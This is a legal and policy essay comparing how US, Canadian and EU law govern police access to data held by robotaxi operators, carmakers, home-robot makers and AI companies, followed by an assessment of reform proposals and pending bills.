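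Federal agencies have kept buying personal data. In September 2025, 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement was acquiring a tool that uses data on the daily movements of hundreds of millions of phones. Earlier that year it reported that a data company owned by major airlines was selling passengers' itineraries to Customs and Border Protection. The records came from bookings made through travel agencies, so the travel agency example in Justice Alito's *Chatrie* dissent is still current. The company later said it would end the programme. In March 2026 Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told senators that the bureau buys commercially available information.

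### Carmakers

Car companies have sold data about ordinary drivers, mainly for insurance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors (GM) of collecting drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds and selling data about their driving without proper consent. The FTC's final order, issued in January 2026, bars GM for five years from giving location and driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies and, for 20 years, requires consent for most other collection and sharing. Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey found that Honda had also sold data from 97,000 cars, for about 26 cents per car.

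The FTC order does more to protect drivers from secret sales of their data than from the police, who can still serve GM with a warrant. But it also reduces the number of companies that hold the data, which leaves government agencies fewer brokers to buy it from.

In 2024 the same senators asked carmakers when they would give location data to the government. Carmakers had promised a decade earlier to insist on a warrant or court order, yet eight of them, including Toyota, BMW and Kia, said they would accept a subpoena. Volkswagen required a warrant only for seven or more days of data. It apparently based that rule on *Carpenter*, and *Chatrie* has since removed much of the reason for the rule, although that case concerned phones. Tesla was among the five carmakers that required a warrant, and was the only one that said it told customers about government demands.

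### What operators promise and how often governments ask

A company with a strict policy on government demands may still volunteer data. After a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, Tesla quickly gave police video from its charging stations, which helped them trace the driver's route. Few people objected, given the circumstances. Waymo's promise to resist requests without valid legal process also doesn't cover data it volunteers, as in San Mateo, where nobody had made a request.

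OpenAI's rules for government demands are more detailed. Under the policy OpenAI (2026) has applied since January, a request must identify the account unambiguously and state a period of time. A demand for everyone who mentioned the clinic would fail the first condition. OpenAI also promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids the notice or there is an exceptional reason to withhold it, such as danger to someone. The notice could give the patient a chance to object.

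| Requests to OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose about elevenfold in eighteen months. Most of these demands never become public. Pfefferkorn (2025) wrote in October about what *Forbes* called the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data, but OpenAI had already counted 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024, though some of those may have come from states. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests, so it evidently does not accept every officer's description of an emergency. The published totals exclude users whom OpenAI reports to police for threats of violence. Bill C-34 would require OpenAI to disclose that number in Canada.

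Other companies' numbers are less informative. Anthropic reports the number of national security demands only as a range, 0–99 for all of 2024, and publishes it after a year's delay. Neuman reports that Google received nearly 290,000 government requests in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in response to more than 80% of them. That total includes requests to Waymo but doesn't count them separately, so riders cannot tell how many cabin videos police requested.

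A company can rewrite any of these policies, as OpenAI did with its referral criteria within months. The policies also don't bind the government. If a judge issued a valid warrant for cabin video that Waymo had promised never to release, Waymo would have to comply or persuade a court to cancel the warrant. If Waymo broke the promise voluntarily, the FTC might accuse it of deceiving its customers, as it accused GM. The passenger would still struggle to keep the video out of a criminal trial, since even stolen papers were admissible under *Burdeau*.

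## How Canada and the European Union regulate the same access

In the United States, a patient can lose constitutional protection for a record because a company holds it. Canada's highest court has rejected that approach and held that a police request to a company for information can itself be a search. Under European Union law, the first question is whether the company should have kept the record at all. Neither system protects the patient better than US law in every respect. For example, Canadian judges can approve some requests on less than probable cause, and EU governments have been slow to follow the EU court's rulings.

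### When Canadian police ask a company

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. In one case, police in Saskatchewan found an internet address that someone was using to download child pornography and, without a court order, asked the internet company whose it was. The account belonged to Matthew Spencer's sister, who lived with him, and police used her details to get a warrant to search their home.

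In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police conducted a search when they asked a company to identify the person behind particular online activity. Linking a person to that activity revealed much more than a name and address, and the Court treated anonymity as part of privacy. Canada's privacy statute for businesses lets companies give police some information, but the Court held that it did not give police a power to search. Spencer still lost, because the police had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully and the offences were serious.

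Ten years later, the Court extended this protection to the internet address itself. Calgary police investigating fraudulent purchases from a liquor store asked Moneris, its payment processor, for the internet addresses the buyer had used. They then got a court order for the names linked to those addresses, as *Spencer* required. In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), the Court held by five votes to four that the first request was also a search, and ordered a new trial. According to York University's *R v Bykovets*, a commentary on the case, the majority worried that police could combine addresses from many websites to learn about someone's health or politics before asking for a name. The dissenters objected that there was no evidence police had done this, but agreed that police need a judge's approval to connect online activity with a person.

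In the clinic example, an American detective could probably get the patient's basic account details from the AI company with a subpoena, but a Canadian detective would ordinarily need a judge's approval. The reasoning behind the Canadian requirement should also apply to asking a robotaxi company who rode to the clinic at nine, since the answer would also connect an identifiable person with something they did anonymously.

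Canada's Criminal Code lets a judge order a company to produce location data if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has committed an offence and that the data will assist the investigation. For most other documents, including video and conversations, police need reasonable grounds to believe that the material will provide evidence, a higher standard that is close to probable cause. Canadian police could therefore get the patient's trip log and the phone's position on a lower standard than American police must normally meet for the phone's position after *Chatrie*.

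### Homes and streets in Canada

Canadian law also protects homes less than US law does in one respect. In *R. v. Tessling* (2004), police flew over a house with a heat camera. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this was not a search, because the image was too crude to show what anyone was doing inside. The US Supreme Court had decided the opposite in *Kyllo* three years earlier. A Canadian prosecutor could cite *Tessling* to get a robot's bare list of start times, but the case would help very little with a floor plan and not at all with video from a bedroom.

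Canada protects absent housemates better than the United States does. In *R. v. Reeves* (2018), a woman let police take the home computer she shared with her partner, Thomas Reeves. The Supreme Court of Canada held that she could not give up his privacy rights, and excluded the evidence. If the patient's partner handed over the robot while the patient was at the clinic, American police could often rely on that consent, but Canadian police would need a warrant or some other legal authority.

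The woman at the clinic door has a somewhat better argument in Canada too. In *R. v. Jarvis* (2019), a teacher had secretly filmed students with a camera hidden in a pen. The Court held that the students could expect not to be filmed this way, even though others in the school could see them. *Jarvis* was a voyeurism case, and a passing car's camera is much less intrusive, so the woman would probably still lose a case over a single clip. But the Court distinguished being recorded from being seen, which would help her challenge a month of clips.

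She might also object to how the company got the video. In 2021, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had broken the federal Privacy Act by using Clearview AI, a company that had unlawfully collected billions of pictures of faces from the internet. The commissioner reasoned that police could not lawfully collect personal information from a company that had no right to it, but the RCMP disagreed. The commissioner's position is nearly the reverse of *Burdeau*, where the US Supreme Court let prosecutors keep stolen papers.

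### Bill C-22

Canada's government wants to make police access easier. Its lawful-access bill passed the House of Commons in June 2026 and the Senate, by 58 votes to 6, on 3 December (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). It is not yet law because the House must still consider the Senate's amendments.

Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026), in the version passed in June, a judge could, on reasonable suspicion, order anyone "who provides services to the public" to produce subscriber information. That includes robotaxi companies, robot makers, AI companies and clinics. Subscriber information covers a customer's identity, the types of services provided, the dates of service and the devices used. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026), the government's statement on the bill's constitutionality, argues that this information "does not by itself constitute particularly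 sensitive information", which is hard to accept when the company is a clinic. Under a separate power, telephone and internet companies could be made to confirm that someone is a customer without a judge's approval, but that power excludes medical information. The subscriber order has no such exclusion, so a patient would depend on the judge to refuse or narrow it.

The bill would also let the government require certain companies to keep metadata (data about communications and services, not their content) for up to six months. The requirement could not cover content, browsing history or social media activity, but it could cover location. The first rules would apply to listed classes of "core providers". A minister could also impose similar duties on an individual company, with approval from an independent commissioner. The definition of an electronic service is broad enough to include a robotaxi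 fleet or an AI agent, so an operator that now deletes its location logs after a month might have to keep them for six months.

*Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) describes how a Canadian Senate committee rejected a proposal to limit retention to data that companies already collect, then split 6–6 on whether to reopen the question. A senior RCMP officer told the committee that it "becomes problematic" if a provider says that collecting the data does not fit its business. The committee did require each obligation to be necessary and proportionate, over the objection of the bill's sponsor, but the House could still remove that safeguard.

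The bill confirms that police may accept and act on information that a company volunteers. If OpenAI reported the patient's angry message about a doctor to Canadian police, *Spencer* would not protect the patient, because the police had not asked for the message.

### What European operators may keep

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what companies may collect and keep, while the Law Enforcement Directive governs what police may do with personal data. Each member state has to put the directive into national law.

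Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for holding personal data, must collect no more than its purpose requires and must not keep the data longer than necessary. Health data gets extra protection. A robotaxi company could justify keeping the patient's trip log long enough to handle payment and complaints, but it would struggle to justify keeping it for as long as the account stays open, as Waymo's policy provides. This matters to the patient because police cannot get a log that the company has deleted.

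The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued guidance on connected vehicles in 2021. The Board advises companies to process data inside the car where possible and to collect location only when they need it. It also says that satisfying police requests is not by itself a legitimate purpose for processing data, so an operator cannot keep a video archive just because police may find it useful. The guidance does not cover cameras that film public places, because the rules differ between countries, so it helps passengers much more than passers-by.

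The GDPR protects her even though she has no account. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner put up a camera after people attacked his house. It also filmed the street, and he gave police a recording that identified two suspects. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that data protection law applied to him, though it accepted that protecting his home might justify the filming. A robotaxi company could make a similar safety argument because its cars cannot drive without cameras. That argument would justify filming the woman more easily than storing a clear picture of her face for a year.

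### The Court of Justice on police access

Three lines of cases limit what governments can demand. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that governments generally cannot make phone and internet companies keep everyone's location and traffic data to fight crime. They can require this for a limited time when there is a serious threat to national security, and they can require more targeted retention to fight serious crime. Under a similar rule, a law requiring a robotaxi company to keep records of every trip in case police need them would be hard to justify.

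In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the Court of Justice held that police may obtain phone data that reveals someone's private life only to deal with serious crime or a serious threat to public security, however short the period the data covers. An Estonian court had convicted a woman of several thefts, the smallest involving goods worth a few euros, and of other offences, partly on the basis of her phone records. A prosecutor had approved the requests for those records. The Court of Justice held that a court or independent body must approve access first, and that a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough.

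Like *Chatrie*, this rule does not exempt short records, but it is stricter about which offences justify access. An American judge can issue a warrant for location data to investigate a minor theft if there is probable cause. However, *Prokuratuur* and *La Quadrature du Net* rest on a directive about electronic communications, which does not ordinarily cover a robotaxi company's own trip log. The patient would have to argue that the same fundamental rights require the same result there.

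*Landeck* (2024) is more useful for records that a phone company does not hold. Austrian customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel, and police seized the recipient's phone and tried to unlock it without getting a court's approval or telling him. Applying the Law Enforcement Directive, the Court of Justice held that a court or independent body must approve such access beforehand, except in urgent cases. Police must also tell the person once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation. The Court did not limit such access to investigations of serious crime, because that would make too many offences impossible to investigate. If police seized the patient's home robot and tried to read its memory, the patient could reasonably argue for the same safeguards.

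The EU protects the name behind an internet address less than Canada does. In a second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling in 2024, the Court of Justice allowed a French agency to identify people suspected of sharing copyrighted files, usually without prior approval from a court. Companies had to store the data in a way that prevented the agency from drawing detailed conclusions about people's lives.

### Which operators the e-Evidence Regulation covers

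Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed authorities in one EU country to send orders for data directly to a company in another. Companies have ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency, according to IEU Monitoring. The Regulation also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer covered services in the EU. Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* notes that the Regulation applies only to data a company already has when it receives an order, and does not require general data retention.

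The Regulation covers communications services, internet-address services, and other online services that let users communicate with each other or that store or process data for them. Services that store or process data are covered only if storage is "a defining component of the service", according to the definition quoted in *Definitions*, an Irish government page on gov.ie. The Regulation excludes financial services, so it doesn't cover the patient's card payment.

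A robotaxi company is probably outside it too. In *Elite Taxi* (2017), the Court of Justice held that Uber's service connecting passengers with non-professional drivers was a transport service, not an online service in the legal sense. That argument is even stronger for a company that owns the cars. A home robot's maker is a harder case, because storage is not a defining part of a vacuum cleaner but may well be a defining part of a subscription that keeps the robot's video for its owner. The case for coverage is fairly strong for an AI agent that saves conversations, files and memories for its user, but not for one that deletes everything after each task.

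Law enforcement authorities have also questioned which providers the new rules cover, according to eucrim's *Sixth SIRIUS Report*, a summary of a 2024 EU report on electronic evidence. To get data from an operator the Regulation doesn't cover, police must use national law or older forms of cooperation between countries. Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2025) notes that those procedures were not designed for electronic evidence.

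For a covered company, the safeguards depend on the type of data requested. A prosecutor can approve an order for basic subscriber data in any criminal case. An order for a conversation needs a judge, and generally an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. EuroISPA's *The e-Evidence Regulation and its fundamental changes for cross-border interaction* (2025) explains that the authorities in the company's country can object only to orders for some kinds of data, and only on set grounds. The investigating country does not have to notify them if it believes that the crime happened on its territory and that the person lives there. For example, if German police seek a German patient's conversation from a company's office in Ireland, the Irish authorities may not be told.

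An American AI company could also face conflicting legal duties. The US Stored Communications Act, where it applies, bars providers from giving content to a foreign government unless an exception or an agreement between the countries allows it. The Regulation lets a company object on this ground and have a court in the ordering country consider the conflict, but the court can still uphold the order. Canada's Bill C-22, by contrast, would let a judge authorise police to request subscriber and transmission data from foreign companies, but would not make them comply.

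### How the outcomes compare

| Record | United States | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi trip log | Disputed; a subpoena may be enough | Probably a judge's order, on reasonable suspicion | The GDPR limits how long it exists; national law governs access |
| One street clip of the woman | Probably not a search | Probably not a search, though *Jarvis* helps her | The company must justify keeping it; police need a basis in national law |
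| Home robot's video | Unsettled, but the resident has the better argument | Order or warrant on reasonable belief; a housemate cannot waive the patient's rights | The GDPR limits storage; *Landeck* supports prior approval if police search the robot |
| Conversation with the agent | Usually a warrant in practice | Order or warrant on reasonable belief | A judge's order for a sufficiently serious offence, if the e-Evidence Regulation applies |

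The largest difference is that in the United States the woman has to show that police searched her, while in the EU she can complain to a privacy regulator about the company even if police never ask for the video. She still has to find out which company filmed her, and regulators do not always act forcefully. After a Dutch investigation, Tesla changed its parked cars' cameras in 2023 to film less by default, but the regulator did not fine Tesla, partly because it held the cars' owners responsible for the filming.

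Governments have also been slow to comply. Spain missed the 2018 deadline for putting the Law Enforcement Directive into national law, and the Court of Justice fined it €15 million in 2021 for the long delay. The same year, France's highest administrative court allowed general retention of phone data to continue because of a lasting threat to national security, relying on the exception in *La Quadrature du Net*.

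A person who wins in the Court of Justice may still gain nothing. Graham Dwyer, an Irish architect convicted of murder partly through his phone's location data, challenged the law under which phone companies had kept that data. In 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that EU law forbids general retention of location data for fighting serious crime. But it left Irish courts to decide whether prosecutors could use the evidence, and in 2024 Ireland's Supreme Court upheld his conviction.

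## Proposed reforms, tested on the same example

Most reform proposals start from someone like the patient, who has accounts with the companies and gave them information. Such a proposal can protect the patient's trip log, home map and conversation with the agent very well without protecting the woman whom the robotaxi filmed at the clinic door, because she has no account and gave the company no information.

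### Ending the third-party doctrine

The simplest proposal is for the Supreme Court to overrule *Miller* and *Smith*. Justice Gorsuch considers the doctrine indefensible, and the Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Supreme Court’s last best chance to stop the surveillance state* argues for ending it. The patient would then probably win on all three records, because the government could no longer rely on a company's possession of them. The change would not help the woman, because the government argues that she was in public view.

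Kerr's *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine* (2009) defends a rule that he admitted nearly every other scholar condemned. His main argument is that criminals usually have to commit part of a crime in public, where police can watch without a warrant and gather enough evidence to get one. A company's services can replace that public part. Without a telephone, the man who harassed the robbery victim in *Smith* would have had to drive to her house, and an officer could have followed him. The pen register gave police roughly what they would have learned by following him. Kerr argues that if police needed probable cause for every company record, they would often need the evidence before they could look for it.

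A robotaxi can hide part of a crime. Witnesses can see the number plate of a burglar who drives his own car. If he takes a robotaxi, they see only the operator's plate, and police need the operator's records to learn who was inside. An AI agent could hide more, since someone planning a fraud could have it find the victims, write to them and move the money.

The police who investigated the San Francisco yoga studio burglary got a warrant, but they could not get the cabin video because Waymo had already erased it. Police can usually show probable cause when they know where and when a crime happened. Kerr's argument is stronger for fraud or drug dealing, where police may have only a tip and want records to find out whether there was a crime. The Pacific Legal Foundation is right that a warrant is not hard to get when there is probable cause, but in those cases police may not have probable cause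 yet.

Kerr also defends the doctrine for its clarity. An officer can tell that a record is on a company's server, but not how it got there or what the customer expected. This argument is much weaker now, because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* already make officers consider such things for anything other than a phone's location. Abolishing the doctrine might even make the law clearer.

Kerr did not think the doctrine needed to cover the contents of communications, so a judge could accept his whole defence of it and still require a warrant for the patient's conversation with the agent. He also pointed out that statutes, legal privileges and the companies' own rights protect people where the Fourth Amendment does not, but these offer little protection for cabin and street video.

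Abolishing the third-party doctrine need not end undercover work, even though an informant is also someone a suspect chose to tell. Amy Peikoff proposed a way to keep secret agents without the doctrine in a 2014 article, which Americans for Prosperity cited in its *Chatrie* brief. The Pacific Legal Foundation observes that courts have never enforced a promise between criminals to conceal a crime. They might well enforce an AI company's promise to keep a conversation private, which is a principled reason to treat the company differently from an informant. By the time Kerr wrote, more than a dozen state supreme courts had rejected the doctrine, in whole or in part, under their own constitutions, and police in those states evidently still solve crimes.

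### Data as property

Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* would instead have courts ask whether the data belongs to the user. Harper (2026) regretted in *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie* that the other conservative justices had done so little to improve the law.

This approach suits the agent's log best, at least if the user can read, export and delete it. The home map fits nearly as well, because the owner names the rooms and bought the robot that made it. The trip log is a doubtful case, because the operator owns the car and writes the terms. A court would need a much broader idea of property to find that the woman owns part of a video that a stranger's car took of her.

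To stop companies from using contracts to avoid this rule, a legislature could declare certain data the user's property regardless of the contract's terms. Doing the same for pictures of people in public would be unwise, because a newspaper photographer would then need permission from everyone in a crowd.

In *Rethinking Privacy*, Price (2016) relied on another word in the Fourth Amendment, "papers". He wanted it to protect data that people create when they express themselves or associate with others, including data in the cloud. A conversation with an agent fits that description easily, and a list of trips to a church or a union office might fit it, but a floor plan does not.

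### Whether the user had a real choice

The most developed recent proposal comes from Burdette (2026), in *Post-Carpenter Confusion to Post-Chatrie Clarity*, written before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*. In *Carpenter*, the Court considered both how revealing the phone records were and whether Carpenter could have avoided creating them. Burdette would separate these questions. A court would first decide whether there had been a search by looking only at the information, including how revealing and comprehensive it was. It would then consider the user's choice when deciding whether police needed a warrant. Police would need one if the disclosure was inescapable or automatic. If it was neither, the user had made a meaningful choice and police would not need one.

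The change could affect who wins. A defendant ordinarily has to show that police searched him, while the government has to prove that an exception to the warrant requirement applies. Under Burdette's rule, the government would therefore have to prove that the user really chose to share the data. Burdette also shows that several appeals court judges had already discussed the two questions separately, including judges who disagreed about the result in *Chatrie*.

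The rule gives mixed results for the clinic visit. Police might not need a warrant for the destination, because the patient typed in the clinic's address and could have taken a bus. They would need one for the route and times, because the car logged those automatically. Dividing a single trip log this way is awkward, especially as the route ends at the clinic. The rule protects the home map better. Nobody has to own a robot vacuum cleaner, but the robot draws the map without further action by the owner, and automatic disclosure is enough to require a warrant.

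Burdette's rule works worst for the conversation with the agent. The patient chose to use an agent and typed every word, so the disclosure wasn't automatic and probably wasn't inescapable. The screenshots and stored memories would get more protection than the patient's own account of the symptoms. Burdette could answer that AI agents may become as hard to avoid as phones, but then the patient's rights would depend on how many other people use agents. Justice Kagan rejected that kind of inquiry in *Chatrie*.

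The rule protects the woman at the door surprisingly well. She could not reach the clinic without passing the cameras, and they recorded her automatically. If a court found that obtaining a month of clips revealed enough to be a search, the government could not claim that she had chosen to share them. Obtaining a single clip would probably still not count as a search, because it shows so little.

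Holland (2020), in *A Third-Party Doctrine for Digital Metadata*, also proposes weighing choice against privacy, but to produce fixed rules for police. A court would assess how likely a category of data is to reveal something sensitive, then how necessary the service is and how much control users have over what it sends. It would then announce one rule for the whole category. Police would know in advance, for example, that they need a warrant for trip logs. But an AI agent's action log can contain a bare web address on one line and a medical complaint on the next, so a court would first have to decide what the category is.

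### Companies that owe loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, thinks companies that people must trust with sensitive data should owe their users duties of care and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do to their patients and clients. He calls these companies "information fiduciaries". Kiel Brennan-Marquez applied a similar idea to police searches in *Fourth Amendment Fiduciaries* (2015). He argued that people may have to accept the risk that a friend will talk to the police, but not the risk that someone with a duty to protect their interests will.

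An AI agent is the natural candidate for a duty of loyalty, because people share private information with it so that it can act for them. But *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that the company behind an agent can steer it against the user, for instance by having it skip a cheaper offer, and the user may never find out. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a proposal by Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, to adapt the duty of loyalty to such companies, which she calls "shadow principals".

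In a 2019 article, Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best objection to a loyalty rule. They doubted that a company that makes money from users' data could be loyal to those users while owing duties to its shareholders. A legislature would therefore probably have to create the rule and also restrict what the company may do with the data. The rule could still allow some reports to the police. Therapists owe their patients confidentiality, but in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) California's supreme court held that they may have to act to protect someone a patient threatens.

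A duty of loyalty fits the other records less well. A robotaxi company has to drive carefully, but passengers do not generally confide in it. A home robot's maker is somewhere in between, particularly if its employees can see into the house. The robotaxi company has no relationship with the woman on the pavement, so it owes her no loyalty.

### Rules that reach people without accounts

*Structural Sensor Surveillance* (2020), by law professor Andrew Ferguson, treats the network of sensors that cities build into roads and lampposts as one system for Fourth Amendment purposes, and recommends designing it to limit what police can learn. Applying the same approach to a robotaxi fleet would help the woman more than any theory based on accounts. A judge would consider whether police could use the fleet to reconstruct her movements, even if they had asked for only one clip.

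It would also mean that police might need a warrant for ten minutes of footage of a street fight. That burden is modest, because the fight itself gives them probable cause. A more serious problem is that an operator can add cameras, or add face recognition through a software update, so a January ruling about the fleet may be wrong by June. Judges are also not well equipped to inspect software. A city that licensed fleets could set conditions beforehand, such as no face index and deletion within a week, which would give the court specific rules to examine.

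Gray, who wants courts to treat more technology companies as state agents, proposes relaxing the rules on state action and standing in a chapter on robots for a Cambridge handbook. Standing rules limit who may object to a search. In earlier work, he stressed that the Fourth Amendment protects a right of "the people", which he reads as a right they hold together. Wider standing could let someone challenge a fleet-wide search even if police had not singled them out. A broader view of state action could restrict what companies voluntarily give the government, including an AI company's reports about conversations.

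The usual objection to wider standing is that the man who committed the assault outside the clinic might escape conviction because police had invaded the woman's privacy. A court could avoid that by letting people sue to stop a practice without letting every defendant exclude the evidence. The activists who challenged Baltimore's surveillance planes brought a similar suit, but they had to know that the planes existed. It is harder to find out about a practice when police quietly send requests to a private company.

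### Why Lopez prefers legislation

Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, argues that judges will gradually weaken *Chatrie* whatever theory they adopt. She teaches policing law at Georgetown and was a senior civil rights official at the Justice Department. She reasons that judges mostly rule on searches when a defendant tries to exclude evidence. In those cases, the search has always found something, and a ruling against the police may free a guilty person. Nobody in the courtroom represents the other people whose records police looked at.

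Google, by contrast, saw the requests before anyone knew what they would find, and had millions of innocent customers to consider. It contested roughly 3,000 geofence warrants that judges had already signed, and police did not pursue 2,500 of them. Lopez concludes that Google may have restrained police better than the courts will. It is hard to believe that most of those 2,500 warrants were vital, although some officers may have given up only because they lacked the time or the lawyers to argue with Google.

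Her argument is especially strong for the woman at the clinic, who will probably never appear in court, because a legislature can write a rule for people like her without waiting for a case. Lopez cites a model state law from a University of Colorado law school clinic that would allow geofence searches only for serious crimes, and only when other methods had failed or were not feasible. Utah already requires a warrant for geofence data, with some exceptions. Other groups want to ban reverse warrants completely.

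Legislatures have their own weaknesses, such as leaving outdated rules in place. The Stored Communications Act still has a 180-day rule from 1986, and a statute that named robotaxis but not delivery robots could become just as outdated.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has passed none of the main bills on this subject. Wade's *The Clocks Are Striking Thirteen* traces the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to a 2021 Senate bill, which its sponsors reintroduced with identical text in 2023. The act is now Title II of the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which Senators Wyden, Lee, Warren and Lummis introduced in March. LegiPlex, a legislative tracker, lists related bills in both houses.

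| Bill | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government Surveillance Reform Act (S. 4082) | Bans federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers | In the Senate Judiciary Committee since 12 March |
| H.R. 7901 | Contains the same Title II | Introduced in the House |
| Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act (H.R. 7816) | Includes the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Introduced in the House |
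| Government Surveillance Transparency Act (S. 3918; H.R. 7738 in the House) | Requires eventual notice to targets and limits secrecy orders | In a Senate committee since February; introduced in the House |

All of them will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A ban on agencies buying data could still pass as part of another bill. Section 702, the foreign intelligence law, expired in June, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), which urged Congress to use the pause to restrict warrantless surveillance. The campaign group Demand Progress, in *Don't hand Trump warrantless mass surveillance powers in year-end defense budget!*, opposes renewing section 702 through the annual defence bill unless Congress also stops agencies from buying data.

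A purchase ban would matter if a robotaxi company or an app sold the patient's location. Wade reports that the broker SafeGraph's data on visits to Planned Parenthood cost a little over $160. Some sets covered as few as four or five devices, making the visitors much easier to identify. The ban would not cover data that a company gives away or that police demand with a subpoena. The ban in S. 4082 concerns federal law enforcement, so it might not stop a city's police from buying the same data.

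Supporters of these purchases object that advertisers and foreign governments could still buy what the FBI could not. That is a good reason to restrict brokers too, but the FBI, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. Wade would combine the purchase ban with special protection for sensitive kinds of data and with features of California's Delete Act, which lets residents use one request to tell all registered brokers to delete their data. The deletion right would help the patient, but the woman could hardly use it for a video that does not include her name.

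### Warrant rules for recordings and AI conversations

A statute could require a warrant for data from autonomous vehicles and robots. A 2021 Senate bill, the Closing the Warrantless Digital Car Search Act, would have covered data inside cars, but it lapsed. According to Criminal Legal News, police in Arizona must typically get a warrant for robotaxi footage under the state's rules on electronic records.

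The wording of a warrant law would determine whom it protects. California's covers the patient's own robot but not the operator's cameras. A better law would protect anyone the vehicle or robot recorded and would not let the operator consent for them. Police would object that they often need a clip quickly and that it may show nothing private. But they could still use the emergency exception, and Chandler police got a warrant for Waymo video of a hit-and-run in 2019. A legislature could also exempt short clips of a reported crime if police agreed to leave other people's faces blurred.

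Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued since 2025 that conversations with AI should have something like the privilege that protects conversations with a doctor or lawyer. This would go much further than a warrant rule, since a warrant does not override a privilege. The patient would benefit, but so might the man accused of the shootings at Florida State University, whose questions to ChatGPT are important evidence. An exception for people planning crimes would deal with that case, but judges would have to read many conversations to decide which ones it covered.

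A warrant rule is much easier to justify. OpenAI already requires a warrant for the content of conversations, so the rule would place little extra burden on investigators. It would also bind companies with vaguer policies, and the patient would not have to go to court to find out whether the Fourth Amendment already requires a warrant.

Neither rule does much to protect the other people who appear in the agent's log. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that critics worried mainly about the person at the other end, who gets no notice and cannot opt out. If the patient's sister had written about her own illness, her message could reach the agent's operator because the patient connected an account. *Who are you?* suggests putting the controls in the messaging service, which can notify her and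 honour her refusal. That would work better than relying on the AI company, because the messaging service can already identify her.

### Later use, notice and request counts

Street video obtained through a valid request will still show people who have nothing to do with the crime. Levenson, the Loyola law professor, suggested to the Daily Journal that warrants for a car's video should cover only public activities. If the video might also show private ones, a judge or a court-appointed reviewer could watch it first. A statute could also require police to seal or delete everything unrelated and forbid them to run face recognition on it. These rules would protect the woman from a later search of the archive, but the reviewer would still see her at the clinic, which is a reason to blur the video before anyone watches it.

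The *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026* would require the government to eventually notify the targets of criminal surveillance orders. It would also end indefinite sealing and restrict orders that silence companies. If police had obtained the patient's conversation, the patient would at least learn of it. But the woman is not a target, and nobody knows how to reach her. The company could identify her with face recognition, but that would invade her privacy more than the surveillance it would be telling her about.

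Public notice would avoid the problem. After a delay, the operator could publish the street, date and time of each clip it gave to police, and people who had been there could ask for a copy. Waymo already offers a similar request form to people in the United Kingdom. The operator would have to leave out some addresses or make them less exact, since the list might otherwise reveal who had reported a crime.

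An easier reform would be for companies to publish how many requests they receive. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) drew on such reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Waymo does not disclose how often it shares footage, according to Gizmodo. A count alone would not protect anyone, and a count of accounts would leave out bystanders. A useful report would separate cabin video from street video and give the hours and area each request covered, because one request for a square mile of video may affect more people than a hundred requests for trip logs.

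### Keeping less data

A company cannot hand over data it does not hold. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted the change in a footnote, and Justice Alito complained that the Court was ruling on an obsolete procedure. Google's change therefore protected its users from such searches more in practice than the ruling did a year later. But Google made the change itself and could reverse it.

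Police lost a useful method, and investigators of a robbery like the one in *Chatrie* might now never find a suspect. It is hard to say how many cases this affects, and the Court noted "some uncertainty" about how often geofence warrants work. Police can still ask phone companies which phones used the nearby cell sites, but even the smallest sector in *Carpenter* covered more than four times the area of the circle in *Chatrie*. Removing the most precise data may therefore lead to broader searches that expose more innocent people.

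On-device storage would protect the home robot's data well. If the map stayed on the robot, police would have to enter the patient's home to get it, where Fourth Amendment protection is strongest. Encryption with a key that only the owner holds would protect video backed up to a server nearly as well. Neither reform would help much with a robotaxi, because the company owns the car and would still have the trip log if it were stored there instead of on the company's server.

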